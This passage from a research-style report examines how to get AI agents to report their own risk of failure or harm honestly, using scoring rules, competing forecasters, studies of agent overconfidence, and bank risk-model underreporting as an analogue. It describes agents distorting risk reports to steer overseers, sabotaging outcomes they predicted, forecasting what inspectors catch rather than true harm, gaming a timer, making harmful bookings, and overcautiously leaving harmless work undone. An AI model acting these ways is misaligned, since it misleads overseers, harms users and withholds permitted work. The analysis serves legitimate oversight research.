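(r − f(r))² + f(r)(1 − f(r))

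The second term, the uncertainty in the outcome, was fixed when reports had no effect, but now the agent can reduce it. An honest report of 20% has an expected penalty of 0.16. If the agent reports 27.5%, the user takes more care, the real risk falls to 16.25%, and the expected penalty falls to about 0.149. The report is less accurate, but the outcome is predictable enough to lower the total penalty. The exaggeration helps the user here by reducing the risk, but a user who takes the report at face value overestimates the remaining risk by 11.25 percentage points.

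When the best report lies strictly between 0% and 100%, setting the slope of the penalty to zero gives

r − f(r) = f′(r) × (r − 1/2)

The error equals the report's influence on the risk times the report's distance from 50%. The risk of a rare harm is far from 50%, so even a slight influence can badly distort the report. If the honest report is 0.1% and each extra percentage point reported lowers the real risk by a hundredth of a point, the agent's best report is about 0.59%, six times the real risk. If reports instead raise the risk by the same amount, perhaps because nervous users interrupt migrations halfway, its best report is zero.

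More than one report can also be honest when the report affects the outcome. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, a newspaper's AI predicts whether customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and readers react to the prediction. Oesterheld and colleagues assume a reaction under which forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each prove accurate. Under the Brier score, however, the AI does best by announcing that a bank run is certain, although the real chance is then 94.6%. Its expected penalty is 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%.

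Changing the scoring rule helps only partly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule, there are cases where the only honest report isn't the one that scores best. For harms that either happen or don't, an overseer who knows an upper limit on the report's influence can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like. But making the error very small makes the penalties for mistakes extremely uneven. To keep the error below one percentage point in the migration example, an exponential rule of the kind they propose could penalize a small mistake at 10% about 22,000 times as heavily as the same mistake at 30%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule that limits the error tightly enough has such uneven penalties.

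With three or more possible outcomes, such as no loss, recoverable loss and permanent loss, no proper scoring rule can make the error in a report arbitrarily small for a given amount of influence over the outcome. In 948 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the best reports under the Brier score and the real probabilities was 0.10.

The developer can avoid this incentive in training by updating the agent's report to match the risk that its last report produced, without rewarding the agent for having changed that risk. In the migration example, an agent that first reports 30% produces a real risk of 15%. A report of 15% then produces a risk of 22.5%, a report of 22.5% produces 18.75%, and the reports settle at 20%. The method requires many similar migrations and users who keep reacting in the same way. If reports affect the risk more strongly than in this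 example, they can swing back and forth without settling.

### Two forecasters in competition

If a report affects the risk only through what the overseer does next, the overseer can ask for the risk under each possible response, for example with and without an extra backup. But the overseer then has to choose a response, and a single forecaster can steer that choice. Hudson solves this by asking two forecasters and rewarding each one with its own accuracy score minus the other's. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the overseer towards a predictable plan, because that raises both accuracy scores equally.

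In Hudson's main theorem, both forecasters know the true probabilities, and for each plan the overseer believes the more favourable of the two forecasts. With the earlier risks of 50% for the in-place change and 75% for the copy, there are two kinds of harmful lie:

- One forecaster claims that the copy has only a 35% risk, and the overseer uses it. The other can report the true 75% without changing that choice, and gains $16 on average at the liar's expense.
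- One forecaster claims that the in-place change has an 80% risk. The other reports the true 50%, the overseer believes it, and the honest forecaster gains $9 on average.

Either forecaster can guarantee a payment of zero by copying the other, so neither will accept an expected loss. In every equilibrium, the overseer therefore picks the best plan and both forecasters report its risk honestly. They have no incentive to lie about the other plans, though small errors in those reports can go unpenalized. Hudson also proves that any rule that achieves this while treating all outcomes and forecasters alike must make one forecaster's gain equal the other's loss. Training is therefore unlikely to produce this kind of honesty by accident.

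The overseer can strengthen the incentive by sometimes choosing at random between plans it would be willing to run. Both forecasters then do strictly better by reporting honestly on all of those plans. The overseer never has to try a plan that looks catastrophic, which removes much of the drawback of Chen and colleagues' method, but it has no guarantee of getting an exact figure for such plans.

Believing the lower of two risk estimates is safe only under the theorem's assumption that both forecasters know the same things. If one of them misses a fault, the overseer believes its lower estimate and ignores the other's warning. The overseer can average the two reports instead, but that also fails when the forecasters have different information.

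Suppose forecaster A knows that a plan has a 30% risk, B honestly believes the risk is 1%, and both know that the alternative has a 10% risk. If A is honest, the two forecasts for the first plan average 15.5%, so the overseer runs the alternative and A earns nothing. A can profit by understating the risk just enough to get the first plan approved. If A reports 18%, the average is 9.5%, the overseer runs the first plan, and A earns about $7 on average because its report is closer to the truth than B's.

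Hudson tested the method in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. The training algorithm rewarded the forecasting model for its effect on the overseer's choice, which created an incentive to manipulate that choice. Without competition, the model learned to steer the overseer towards predictable actions. Its forecasts for the full set of actions improved at first but then became less accurate, and the overseer's results stopped improving. With competition, the forecasts and the overseer's results both kept improving.

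In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different predictions from the same model stopped the manipulation faster than just taking away the reward for it. The predictions differed because Hudson randomly switched off parts of the model, so their disagreement was mostly noise. The experiments show that the method can tolerate some disagreement, but they don't test a forecaster that has information about a danger that its rival lacks.

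Making agents compete on accuracy also does not remove any stake they have in getting an action approved. If two copies of an agent both want the migration to run, both can understate its risk, and their accuracy rewards still cancel out.

### When the agent can cause the harm it predicts

So far, we have assumed that the agent can affect the outcome only through its report. But a coding agent with access to the database can also destroy the data. *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions* (Shi, Conitzer and Guo, 2009) studies this danger in prediction markets. For example, if a market takes bets on whether a company will release a product on time, an employee could profit by betting against the release and then sabotaging it.

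Under the ordinary Brier payment, an agent that has reported 20% receives $36 if data is lost and $96 if it isn't, so it prefers the data to survive. If it has reported 80%, the figures are reversed, and destroying the data is worth $60. An agent that plans ahead can choose the outcome first and then predict it with certainty. The table compares the ordinary payment with the one that subtracts $100 after a harm:

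| What the agent does | Average payment, $100 × (1 − Brier score) | The same payment, minus $100 after a harm |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the risk at 20% and reports 20% | $84 | $64 |
| Prevents the harm and reports 0% | $100 | $100 |
| Causes the harm and reports 100% | $100 | $0 |

Under the ordinary payment, causing the loss pays as much as preventing it. If preventing the loss takes hours of fixing the script and deleting the table takes one command, the agent does better by deleting the table. The $100 deduction removes this incentive, because no report then pays more after a harm than after a safe outcome. It also raises the reward for fixing the script from $16 to $36. However, an agent that reported 20% would then gain $160 by hiding a loss, up from $60.

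Shi and colleagues describe all the proper scoring rules that never reward the reporter for acting against the overseer's interests. They also show that when n reporters can affect the outcome, the overseer may have to pay about n times as much as it would without this protection. For example, an overseer who asks ten agents with access to the same database must make sabotage unprofitable for each of them.

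If an overseer judges agents by calibration alone, an agent that reports a 20% risk of data loss for every migration can make its record perfectly calibrated by ensuring that one in five destroys data. The overseer can reduce this danger by using a separate estimator, as described in the previous section, with read-only access to the database.

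## Can AI agents learn to report their own chance of failure or harm?

The payments described so far give an agent a reason to report the probability it believes. That report helps an overseer only if the belief is accurate, and tests of current agents suggest that it often isn't.

### What untrained agents report

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 100 programming tasks, most of which required changes to several files. A second copy of each model estimated the first copy's chance of failure, either before work began or after reading the finished patch.

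| Model | Real failure rate | Average reported risk after reading the patch | AUROC before work began | AUROC after reading the patch | AUROC when asked to find bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 65% | 27% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 78% | 23% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

The reviewers reported between about a third and a half of the real risk. Reading the patch didn't help them pick out the failures and may have made them worse at it, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure. On one task, a reviewer put the risk at 55% before seeing the patch because it couldn't confirm the exact name of a setting. After seeing a plausible patch, it lowered its estimate to 18%, but the patch failed.

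These reviewers gained nothing from giving a low estimate in the test, so a stake in approval can't explain their error. An agent that does have a stake may report a risk even lower than its own estimate, which is already too low.

Asking reviewers to hunt for bugs, rather than to confirm that the patch was correct, raised the reported risk by up to 15 percentage points. GPT-5.2-Codex raised its estimates by nearly the same amount on failed tasks (about 12 points) as on successful ones (about 11). The other two models raised their estimates more on failed tasks, which suggests that they found some real faults, but those differences could be due to chance.

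A standard statistical correction improved GPT's calibration more than the bug-finding prompt did. It fits a curve that converts each reported risk into the failure rate usually seen at that level. Calibration error, the average gap between reported risk and failure rate after grouping reports into bands, fell from 42 points to 1, compared with 30 for the bug-finding prompt. But GPT's reports separated riskier tasks from safer ones so poorly that nearly all the corrected figures must lie close to 65%, so the overseer can learn little from them about any particular patch.

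A second opinion from another company's model may not help much either. Before work began, all three models agreed on whether the risk was above or below 50% for 87% of tasks, but they were right on only 13% of those. A scheme that rewarded agreement would have rewarded them highly for mostly wrong estimates. With the bug-finding prompt, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those.

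Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, found the same overconfidence in every model they tested, although most told easy tasks from hard ones better than chance. In one experiment, the researchers offered each model nine programming contracts in a row. A working program earned $1, a broken one cost $1, and the model was capable of about half the tasks. Even with a record of their own failures, all the models kept estimating their average risk of failure at below 50%. Several Claude Sonnet models earned more by learning to decline more contracts, but they hardly improved at telling which ones to decline.

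That experiment also offers some evidence about honesty. The models accepted and declined contracts roughly as their stated probabilities implied, so the numbers seem to reflect whatever guided their choices. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) found a setting where decisions did not match stated probabilities. When agents received fabricated evidence about unanswerable questions, their stated probabilities moved by 3 points and their decisions by 48.

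Some models underestimate their risk of failure much more than others. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks from the description alone, and all of them were overconfident. GLM-5.2 understated its risk of failure by 13 points on one benchmark and 15 on a harder one, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B understated its risk by 38 and 41 points.

### When to ask

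When an agent is asked for its confidence can matter as much as which model it uses. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks, most of them on the web. Confidence stated at the end separated failures from successes well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. No signal they tried exceeded 0.60 halfway through a task or reached 0.70 nine-tenths of the way through. Agents often switched lines of search, 8.5 times per run on one benchmark, so an early report often applied to a plan that the agent later dropped.

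The final reports were much better than those of the coding reviewers, probably because the answers were easier to check. An agent that finds a page matching every clue in a question has good evidence that its answer is right, whereas a patch can look right and still fail tests that the reviewer can't run.

In these experiments, discarding a doubtful research answer and starting again worked better than interrupting a run. Starting again can't undo the destruction of a database, so the nearest equivalent is to have the agent do all the reversible work first, including writing the script and testing it on a copy, and ask for its risk report just before it touches the live data.

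### Rewarding the report along with the answer

Developers commonly train models to reason by giving them a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a Brier penalty to this reward, a method they call RLCR. If r is the reported risk of being wrong, and x is 1 when the answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, the reward is

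(1 − x) − (r − x)²

Apart from its scale, this score is the same as the payment in the previous section that subtracts a flat amount after a harm. If an answer has probability p of being wrong, the model again does best by reporting p, which earns (1 − p)² on average. That average rises as p falls, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Without the point for correctness, it could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and reporting a 100% risk of error.

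The log score doesn't work here, even though it is strictly proper. An answer with an even chance of being right would earn 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, on average, but a deliberately wrong answer with a reported risk of 100% would earn zero. Damani and colleagues prove that the method needs a bounded penalty, small enough that a correct answer always earns more than a predictably wrong one.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed.

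| Training | Wrong answers | Calibration error | AUROC | Calibration error on six other test sets | AUROC on those sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 53 points | 0.54 | 40 points | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 37% | 37 points | 0.50 | 46 points | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 38% | 3 points | 0.69 | 21 points | 0.68 |

The middle row shows what a model would get if it reported no risk on every question. RLCR removed almost all of the calibration error with little or no loss of accuracy, and some of the benefit carried over to unfamiliar questions.

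However, a model could achieve much of that gain without distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that was wrong 38% of the time and always reported a 38% chance of being wrong would have almost no calibration error and a Brier score of about 0.24, compared with RLCR's 0.21. The rise in AUROC is better evidence that the model learned to make this distinction, but with an AUROC of 0.69, many failures still have low reported risks.

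### Predicting how a whole task will end

An agent's task can take dozens of steps, and a sensible step can still lead nowhere. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, therefore scored the report at each step against the final outcome of the whole attempt. The agent, again a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, did household chores in a text-based simulation called ALFWorld. It made six attempts at each task during training, and each attempt's outcome supplied the label for all its steps. In one version, the reward for a report r was

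1 − (r − x)² + 0.1 × 4r(1 − r) + 0.2 if the report was in the right format

where x is 1 if the attempt failed. A separate part of the training signal rewarded success at the task.

The middle term stops reports from collapsing to 0% or 100%, but it also makes the rule improper. An agent that believes the risk is p maximizes its expected reward by reporting (p + 0.2)/1.4. If it believes the risk is 50%, it still does best to report 50%, but if it believes the risk is 1%, it does best to report 15%. This distortion may be tolerable in a game the agent usually loses, but it would ruin reports of rare harms.

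Training with four versions of the reward cut calibration error from 42 points to between 5 and 12. Hathidara warns that much of this improvement came from learning the base rate. About 94% of the steps belonged to attempts that failed, but the untrained agent reported an average risk of only about 53%. Always reporting 94% would have given a Brier score of 0.054 (lower is better), and the trained agents scored between 0.044 and 0.054.

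The agents learned more than the average failure rate. On the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, while an agent rewarded only for the format of its reports reached 0.71. Among the tenth of early steps with the lowest reported risk, the share that ended in failure fell from 51% to between 34% and 44%. Task success stayed at about 20%.

Most of this improvement came from recognising hard tasks. Hathidara also compared successful and failed attempts at the same task, and found no detectable improvement from training in ALFWorld. On the same comparison in a second game, TextWorld, training improved early reports, but the gain disappeared over the full run. The coding agent might similarly know that a certain kind of migration often goes wrong, but not notice that this script names the wrong table. Its reports would then help an overseer decide which jobs to send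 to an engineer, but not help them catch a mistake in a routine job.

The choice of scoring rule seemed to make little difference. On recorded runs from a simulated online shop, rewards based on the Brier score gave an AUROC of 0.86, the log score gave 0.83, and the absolute distance between report and outcome, which is an improper rule, gave 0.84. But AUROC measures only how well the reports rank cases, so badly distorted probabilities can still score well. With enough training, the absolute distance would lead an agent to report any risk below 50% as zero, as explained earlier. The results are reassuring for ranking tasks, but they are no reason to use an improper rule when the probabilities matter.

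Failing attempts tend to run longer, so reports can seem to predict failure when they only track length. In another check on the recorded runs, a formula using only the step number and the length of the agent's output predicted failure better than the trained reports did in two of three environments. After Hathidara removed the effect of length, the trained reports still carried some information, whereas the untrained ones carried almost none.

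### A score for every step

An overseer who wants a fresh risk report at each step can add up proper scores over the run. Raghu and colleagues define such a score as

w₁ × S(r₁, x) + w₂ × S(r₂, x) + … + w_T × S(r_T, x)

S is any strictly proper rule, r₁ to r_T are the successive reports, and the weights w are positive. If the overseer fixes the weights beforehand, the agent gets its best expected score by reporting its current belief at every step, raising its estimate after a mistake and lowering it after a successful test. If the overseer scored only the average or the last report, the agent could misreport individual steps without penalty, as long as the scored figure was accurate.

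The condition on the weights is easy to break. In their experiments, Raghu and colleagues used weights that decline over the run and add up to 1, so each weight depends on the run's actual length. The first report has a weight of 0.18 in a 10-step run and 0.04 in a 50-step run. If successful runs take 10 steps and failed ones take 50, the first report counts more than four times as much when the run succeeds as when it fails. An agent that believes the risk is 50% would then score best by reporting about 18%. The overseer can avoid this by making each weight depend only on the step number.

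Some runs reach a time or step limit before they finish. Raghu and colleagues show that the score stays proper if the overseer replaces the missing outcome with the probability of each possible ending, which it can estimate by restarting the agent many times from the same point. They also give a version that needs less compute, which counts every unfinished run as a failure.

That shortcut doesn't work for harm. The agent would learn to exaggerate the risk if every unfinished migration were treated as a disaster, and to understate it if they were all treated as safe. Neither version of the score covers runs that a monitor stops because they look dangerous, which are the ones an overseer most needs to learn from.

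### From failure to harm

All of these studies measure whether an agent fails at its task. But an agent can also do harm by completing its task perfectly, as *SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) shows with a set of tests. In one example, a colleague asks the agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. One page lists a hot tub at 40°C, and another records that she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. Neither page contains a warning, so the agent has to put the two facts together.

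Across 600 such scenarios, the general-purpose models from outside Anthropic and OpenAI made the harmful booking in between 18% and 92% of runs, even though they almost always opened the page with the relevant information. When the user stated the danger in a sentence, the rate fell to between 1% and 22%. Models that reasoned before acting often wrote down the conflict and then confirmed the booking. The Claude and GPT models made the harmful booking in under 4% of runs, but three of their five configurations left much of the harmless work undone.

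When Zhou and colleagues asked models directly about the same pages, the models did flag the harm. In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) looked inside three smaller models for the cause of this kind of gap between verdict and action. They altered the models' internal states to push their verdicts towards "block", which reliably changed the verdicts. But at the standard strength, this affected the models' choice of action less than 4% as much as an alteration aimed at the action did.

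Training an agent to judge risks better may not change what it does, which is a problem if the agent polices itself. But an overseer with the power to refuse an action can ask for the judgement separately and act on it, even if the agent wouldn't have.

Those judgements were verdicts, though, so they can't distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk. *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026) graded 20 models on how clearly their reasoning showed that they recognised a danger, but this isn't a probability either. Tests that ask agents for a numerical forecast of harm and score it against what happens are hard to find, so almost all the evidence that training can improve agents' numerical forecasts comes from forecasts of task failure.

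*SEAM* could be used to train agents to report their risk of causing harm. Each harmful scenario has a harmless version that differs in a single fact, and the server's records show what the agent booked. A developer could ask the agent for the risk just before the final confirmation and use a Brier score to reward the report. Since half of the scenarios would be harmful, the agent would learn the wrong base rate, but the overseer could correct for that. If one real booking in 1,000 is harmful, the overseer would divide the odds in each report by 999, so a report of 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, would become a risk of about 0.9%. This correction assumes that real dangers resemble the planted ones.

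### Accurate where someone checks

Better scores on such tests still wouldn't prove that an agent reports what it believes. Suppose a developer trains the coding agent on migrations that an inspector examines afterwards, and the inspector finds every loss. An agent that forecasts data loss and an agent that forecasts the inspector's findings would earn the same reward, so the training wouldn't favour either one. Now suppose that, on a new kind of migration, both agents see a 1% chance of a loss that the inspector would notice and a 10% chance of silent corruption that the inspector would miss. The first agent would report an 11% chance of data loss, and the second would report 1%.

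Friedl and colleagues prove two theorems about this ambiguity. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every fully capable agent will end up giving the evaluator's answer instead of its own. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that gives the evaluator's answer.

The second theorem assumes that the training method depends only on agents' behaviour and does not favour some over others among those that perform as well as possible on the training cases. Both theorems assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so that a question about data loss means the same thing to both. The theorems apply to answers that name a single most likely value, but the migration example shows that the same problem arises with probabilities.

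The result doesn't contradict the mathematics of scoring rules. Friedl and colleagues point out that a scoring rule rewards each report from someone whose goals are already fixed, whereas training has to shape the goals themselves. A company paid under a scoring rule will still want the money next year, but a model in use has often stopped receiving rewards, so its honesty depends on the goals it learned in training.

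The impossibility theorem shows that training can produce a dishonest agent, but not how often it will. Real training methods favour some solutions over others and might favour honest reports, though nobody has shown that they do. Developers could also use evidence from inside the model. The theorem doesn't rule this out, and Friedl and colleagues suggest it as a direction for research. More thorough inspections would also help, because they reduce the set of cases where honest and dishonest agents differ.

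Experiments on how agents behave without checks are suggestive at best. When Shang and colleagues rewrote scenarios so that nobody could review an action before it took effect, 52% of the responses that had been safe became unsafe. But removing review also makes the same action more dangerous, so the models were not necessarily exploiting its absence.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) provides a clearer case. It tested whether agents can work on a task for a set time. GPT-6 Astra came closest to the requested times, but in 14 of 158 reviewed runs it appeared to finish early and then wait. In those runs, it met the time target, which the timer could check, but didn't do the work that the user wanted.

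### An estimator that doesn't act

A developer can have a separate model make the forecast, as described earlier, so that the forecaster has no stake in approval. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) shows that language models can forecast well when they have good data. It gave a panel of simulated experts the results of other AI agents on cybersecurity tests and asked them to estimate the success rate of an agent whose results were left out. The calibration errors were between 1.6 and 4.1 points. But estimating an overall rate from the records of similar agents is much easier than judging one unfamiliar script.

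A separate model can be less accurate at predicting errors than the model that gave the answer. Damani and colleagues also trained a second model to predict when the first would be wrong. On familiar questions, its AUROC was 0.66, close to the 0.69 for RLCR's own reports. On the six other test sets, it was 0.58 against 0.68. The researchers suggest that a model judging its own answer can draw on the internal work that produced it.

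In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a more cautious estimator in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* It would consider many theories of how the world works, weight each by its probability given the data, and look for plausible theories that predict harm. An overseer would block an action if such a theory gave it too high a chance of harm.

The reasoning behind a bound of this kind is short. Let w be the weight on the true theory and h the risk of harm under that theory. The average risk across all the theories is at least w × h, because the other theories can only add to it. Therefore

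h ≤ average risk / w

If the average risk is 1 in 10,000 and the true theory has a weight of 1%, the real risk is at most 1%.

The overseer doesn't know which theory is true, but the true theory is unlikely to lose nearly all its weight, however much data arrives. If its weight w starts at w₀, the chance that w ever falls to δ × w₀ or below is at most δ. This holds because the average of 1/w can't rise when the data come from the true theory, and a large fall in w would mean a large rise in 1/w. With a starting weight of 1% and δ set to 5%, the true theory keeps a weight above 1 in 2,000 with at least 95% probability. The overseer can therefore use the highest risk given by any theory above that weight as an upper limit on the real risk.

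A 5% chance that the limit fails is far too high for an overseer who tolerates a risk of 1 in 10,000. Setting δ to 1 in 10,000 means considering every theory with a weight above one in a million. Some of those theories would probably predict disaster from almost any action, so the overseer would refuse nearly everything.

The guarantee also requires the true theory, or one that gives the same predictions, to be on the list from the start. Someone has to define harm in terms that every theory can evaluate. And the estimator has to calculate the weights, which is impossible to do exactly for any realistic set of theories. A neural network could approximate them, but an approximation that is accurate on average could still miss the one alarming theory that the method is meant to find.

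Bengio and colleagues later proposed a broader system called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Friedl and colleagues say their theorems also apply to such systems. Even a predictor that does not seek approval can learn to forecast what the inspector will find instead of what will happen to the data. A cautious Bayesian estimator might handle this ambiguity better than one trained to give a single best answer. It could consider both "no data was lost" and "the inspector missed the loss" and base its warning on the worse of the two, provided that it gave the second a high enough probability.

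## What do operators do when their own risk estimates set what they pay?

AI operators have hardly any record of paying according to their own risk estimates, but large banks have a long one. Since the late 1990s, regulators have let them use their own models to help set their financial reserves.

### How a bank's estimate sets its capital

Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks find capital expensive. In 2008, the largest banks had to hold an average of $1.67 billion in capital for trading risk alone, about half of what they paid out in dividends.

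The models produce a figure called value at risk, which is the loss a bank expects to exceed on only a given share of days. A bank that reports a 99% one-day value at risk of $50 million estimates a 1% chance of losing more than that on tomorrow's trading. The bank reports the size of a loss at a fixed probability, whereas the coding agent reported the probability of a fixed harm. To set the capital requirement, regulators convert the figure to a ten-day loss, usually by multiplying it by √10, and then multiply the result by at least three. With a multiplier of three, $50 million becomes about $474 million of capital, and every million dollars the bank takes off its estimate lowers the requirement by about $9.5 million.

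The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, introduced a check on these estimates in its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996). The supervisor counts how many days the bank lost more than its reported limit over 250 trading days. An accurate 99% limit should be breached on two or three of them.

| Zone | Breaches in 250 days | Capital multiplier |
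|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 to 4 | 3 |
| Yellow | 5 to 9 | 3.4, rising in steps to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 |

In the yellow zone, the bank has to show that its model is sound if it wants to avoid the increase. In the red zone, the increase is automatic, and the supervisor can also forbid the bank to use its model. (The Basel Committee has since replaced this text, but the research below concerns banks that worked under these zones.)

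### What the backtest can catch

If a bank really exceeds its limit with probability q each day, and the days are independent, the chance of exactly k breaches is

C(250, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(250 − k)

where C(250, k) is the number of ways to choose k days out of 250. Adding up the chances of zero to four breaches gives the probability of staying in the green zone:

- honest bank, q = 1%: 8.1 + 20.5 + 25.7 + 21.5 + 13.4 = 89.2%
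- bank whose limit really covers only 98% of days, q = 2%: 0.6 + 3.3 + 8.3 + 14.0 + 17.7 = 43.9%

An honest bank has about an 11% chance of five or more breaches through bad luck, while a bank that exceeds its limit twice as often as it should (98% coverage instead of 99%) has a 44% chance of staying below five. Raising the cutoff to seven breaches would clear nearly all honest banks, but it would also clear 76% of the banks with 98% coverage. The Basel Committee chose three zones because no single cutoff rarely flags honest banks and also rarely misses inaccurate ones.

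The next table shows whether understating the risk saves capital, assuming that daily results follow a normal distribution and that the supervisor always applies the standard increase.

| True coverage | Understatement of value at risk | Chance of five or more breaches | Average multiplier | Average capital (honest bank = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 11% | 3.05 | 100 |
| 98% | 12% | 56% | 3.32 | 96 |
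| 97% | 19% | 87% | 3.63 | 96 |
| 95% | 29% | 99.5% | 3.94 | 91 |

A bank that understates its risk holds less capital than an honest one in every row, even after the penalty. The multiplier can raise the requirement by at most a third, but the formula doesn't limit how far a bank can lower its estimate. The bank also saves immediately, while breaches take months to accumulate. If the test deters banks, it must do so mainly through the extra scrutiny and the threat of losing the model.

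A strictly proper rule exists for this kind of report. Suppose the regulator charged a bank its reported limit each day, plus 100 times any loss beyond that limit. Raising the limit by a dollar would cost the bank a dollar every day and save it $100 on each day its losses exceeded the limit. These balance when the chance of exceeding the limit is exactly 1%, so the bank expects to pay least by reporting its honest limit. But it would owe the most just after its worst losses, when it could least afford to pay.

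### Banks that run short of capital

Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk*, collected limits and breaches from the public filings of 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013. Losses should exceed an accurate 99% limit on 1% of trading days, or about 0.63 times in a 63-day quarter. The banks' limits were too cautious in calm years and far too low in the financial crisis. Breaches averaged 0.09 a quarter before the crisis, 1.52 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 afterwards. UBS once had 25 in a single quarter. Over the whole period the average was 0.54, close to the expected 0.63, because the quiet years offset the crisis.

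A market crash causes breaches even at honest banks. Begley and colleagues therefore compared each bank with its own average, controlled for anything that affected all banks in the same quarter, and tested whether banks had more breaches after starting a quarter with less equity. Differences in how much risk the banks took shouldn't affect the result, because a bank that takes more risk should report a higher limit and still exceed it on one day in 100.

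When a bank's ratio of equity to assets was one standard deviation lower, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter, over twice the usual number. The researchers roughly estimate that such a bank understated its value at risk by about 20%.

Poor models could produce the same pattern if the crisis drained capital from the banks with the worst models. Several checks count against this explanation. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded 2007, when volatile markets first exposed the models' errors, and when they controlled for each bank's earlier breaches. It was stronger at banks with large trading businesses, which had more capital to save, and after a bank's share price fell, when raising new capital is hardest.

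They also compared banks on either side of the boundary between the green and yellow zones. A bank with four or more breaches in the past three quarters can expect to end the year in the yellow zone even if it reports honestly, so one more breach costs it relatively little. Among banks with two to seven recent breaches, those on the yellow side averaged 2.48 breaches in the next quarter, compared with 0.50 on the green side. There is no obvious reason for model quality to change so abruptly at that point, and the researchers found no such jump at the other cutoffs they tried. But the yellow group contained only 24 of the 445 observations, and a bank with many recent breaches may not have fixed its model yet.

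Most of the effect came from the crisis. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, the same shortfall in equity was associated with 4.35 extra breaches. When the researchers left out the crisis years and kept the full set of controls, they could no longer detect the effect.

The timing fits the incentive, because a bank that understates its risk can hold less capital today and, if the backtest exposes it, has to hold more later, when capital may be cheaper. A penalty that deters understatement in a calm year can therefore be too small in a crisis. Begley and colleagues suggest making the penalty depend on how scarce capital is when the bank reports. They also suggest comparing each bank's breaches with the average for all banks that quarter, which would help distinguish understatement from a shock that hit all banks.

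### Different estimates for the same loan

Risk estimates for loans are harder to check than those for trades, because a borrower may default years after the bank estimated the probability. Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks’ Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, avoided this problem by comparing banks' estimates for loans they had made jointly. A borrower's chance of defaulting doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so the banks should report similar figures. An earlier version, *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (2014), gives results for 15 banks and 14,870 loans between 2010 and 2013.

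On average, one bank reported default probabilities 25% below the median for the same loans, and another reported them 69% above it. The low figures tended to come from banks with little capital. A bank with a capital ratio one percentage point lower reported a default probability about 0.07 percentage points lower, on loans where the typical estimate was 0.7%. Across whole portfolios, the gap in estimates between banks with little capital and those with ample capital reached about one percentage point, enough to change the capital a typical loan requires by up to a third.

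Plosser and Santos consider several innocent explanations:

- Bold banks might hold less capital and also expect fewer defaults. But the pattern remained when they compared each bank with itself over time. It was also stronger for privately held companies, about which outsiders know less, and for loans that made up a large part of the bank's portfolio.
- Incompetent banks would make scattered errors, which wouldn't all lean towards lower risk.
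- Some banks might join only the loans they think safer than other banks do. The pattern also held for banks that arranged the loans, which have other reasons to take part.

At banks with little capital, the reported default probabilities explained less of the variation in interest rates on loans than they did at other banks. This suggests that these low-capital banks set their rates using information they left out of their reports, although only eight banks had enough loans for the comparison.

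Other research on shared loans has more mixed results. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found that nine large American banks gave widely different default probabilities, but only a few banks were consistently above or below the median. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, found that estimates differ more for larger loans and where banks disagree about credit models. Honest disagreement could account for much of the spread, though it wouldn't explain why the low estimates come from banks short of capital.

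A bank whose estimate is below the median may be the only accurate one, and comparing it with the median can't show whether it reported less risk than it believed. Data on actual defaults would help, and Plosser and Santos cite evidence from Germany that includes such data. German banks reported lower default probabilities on loans whose capital requirement depended on the banks' own models than on loans under fixed rules, yet the loans under the banks' own models defaulted more often.

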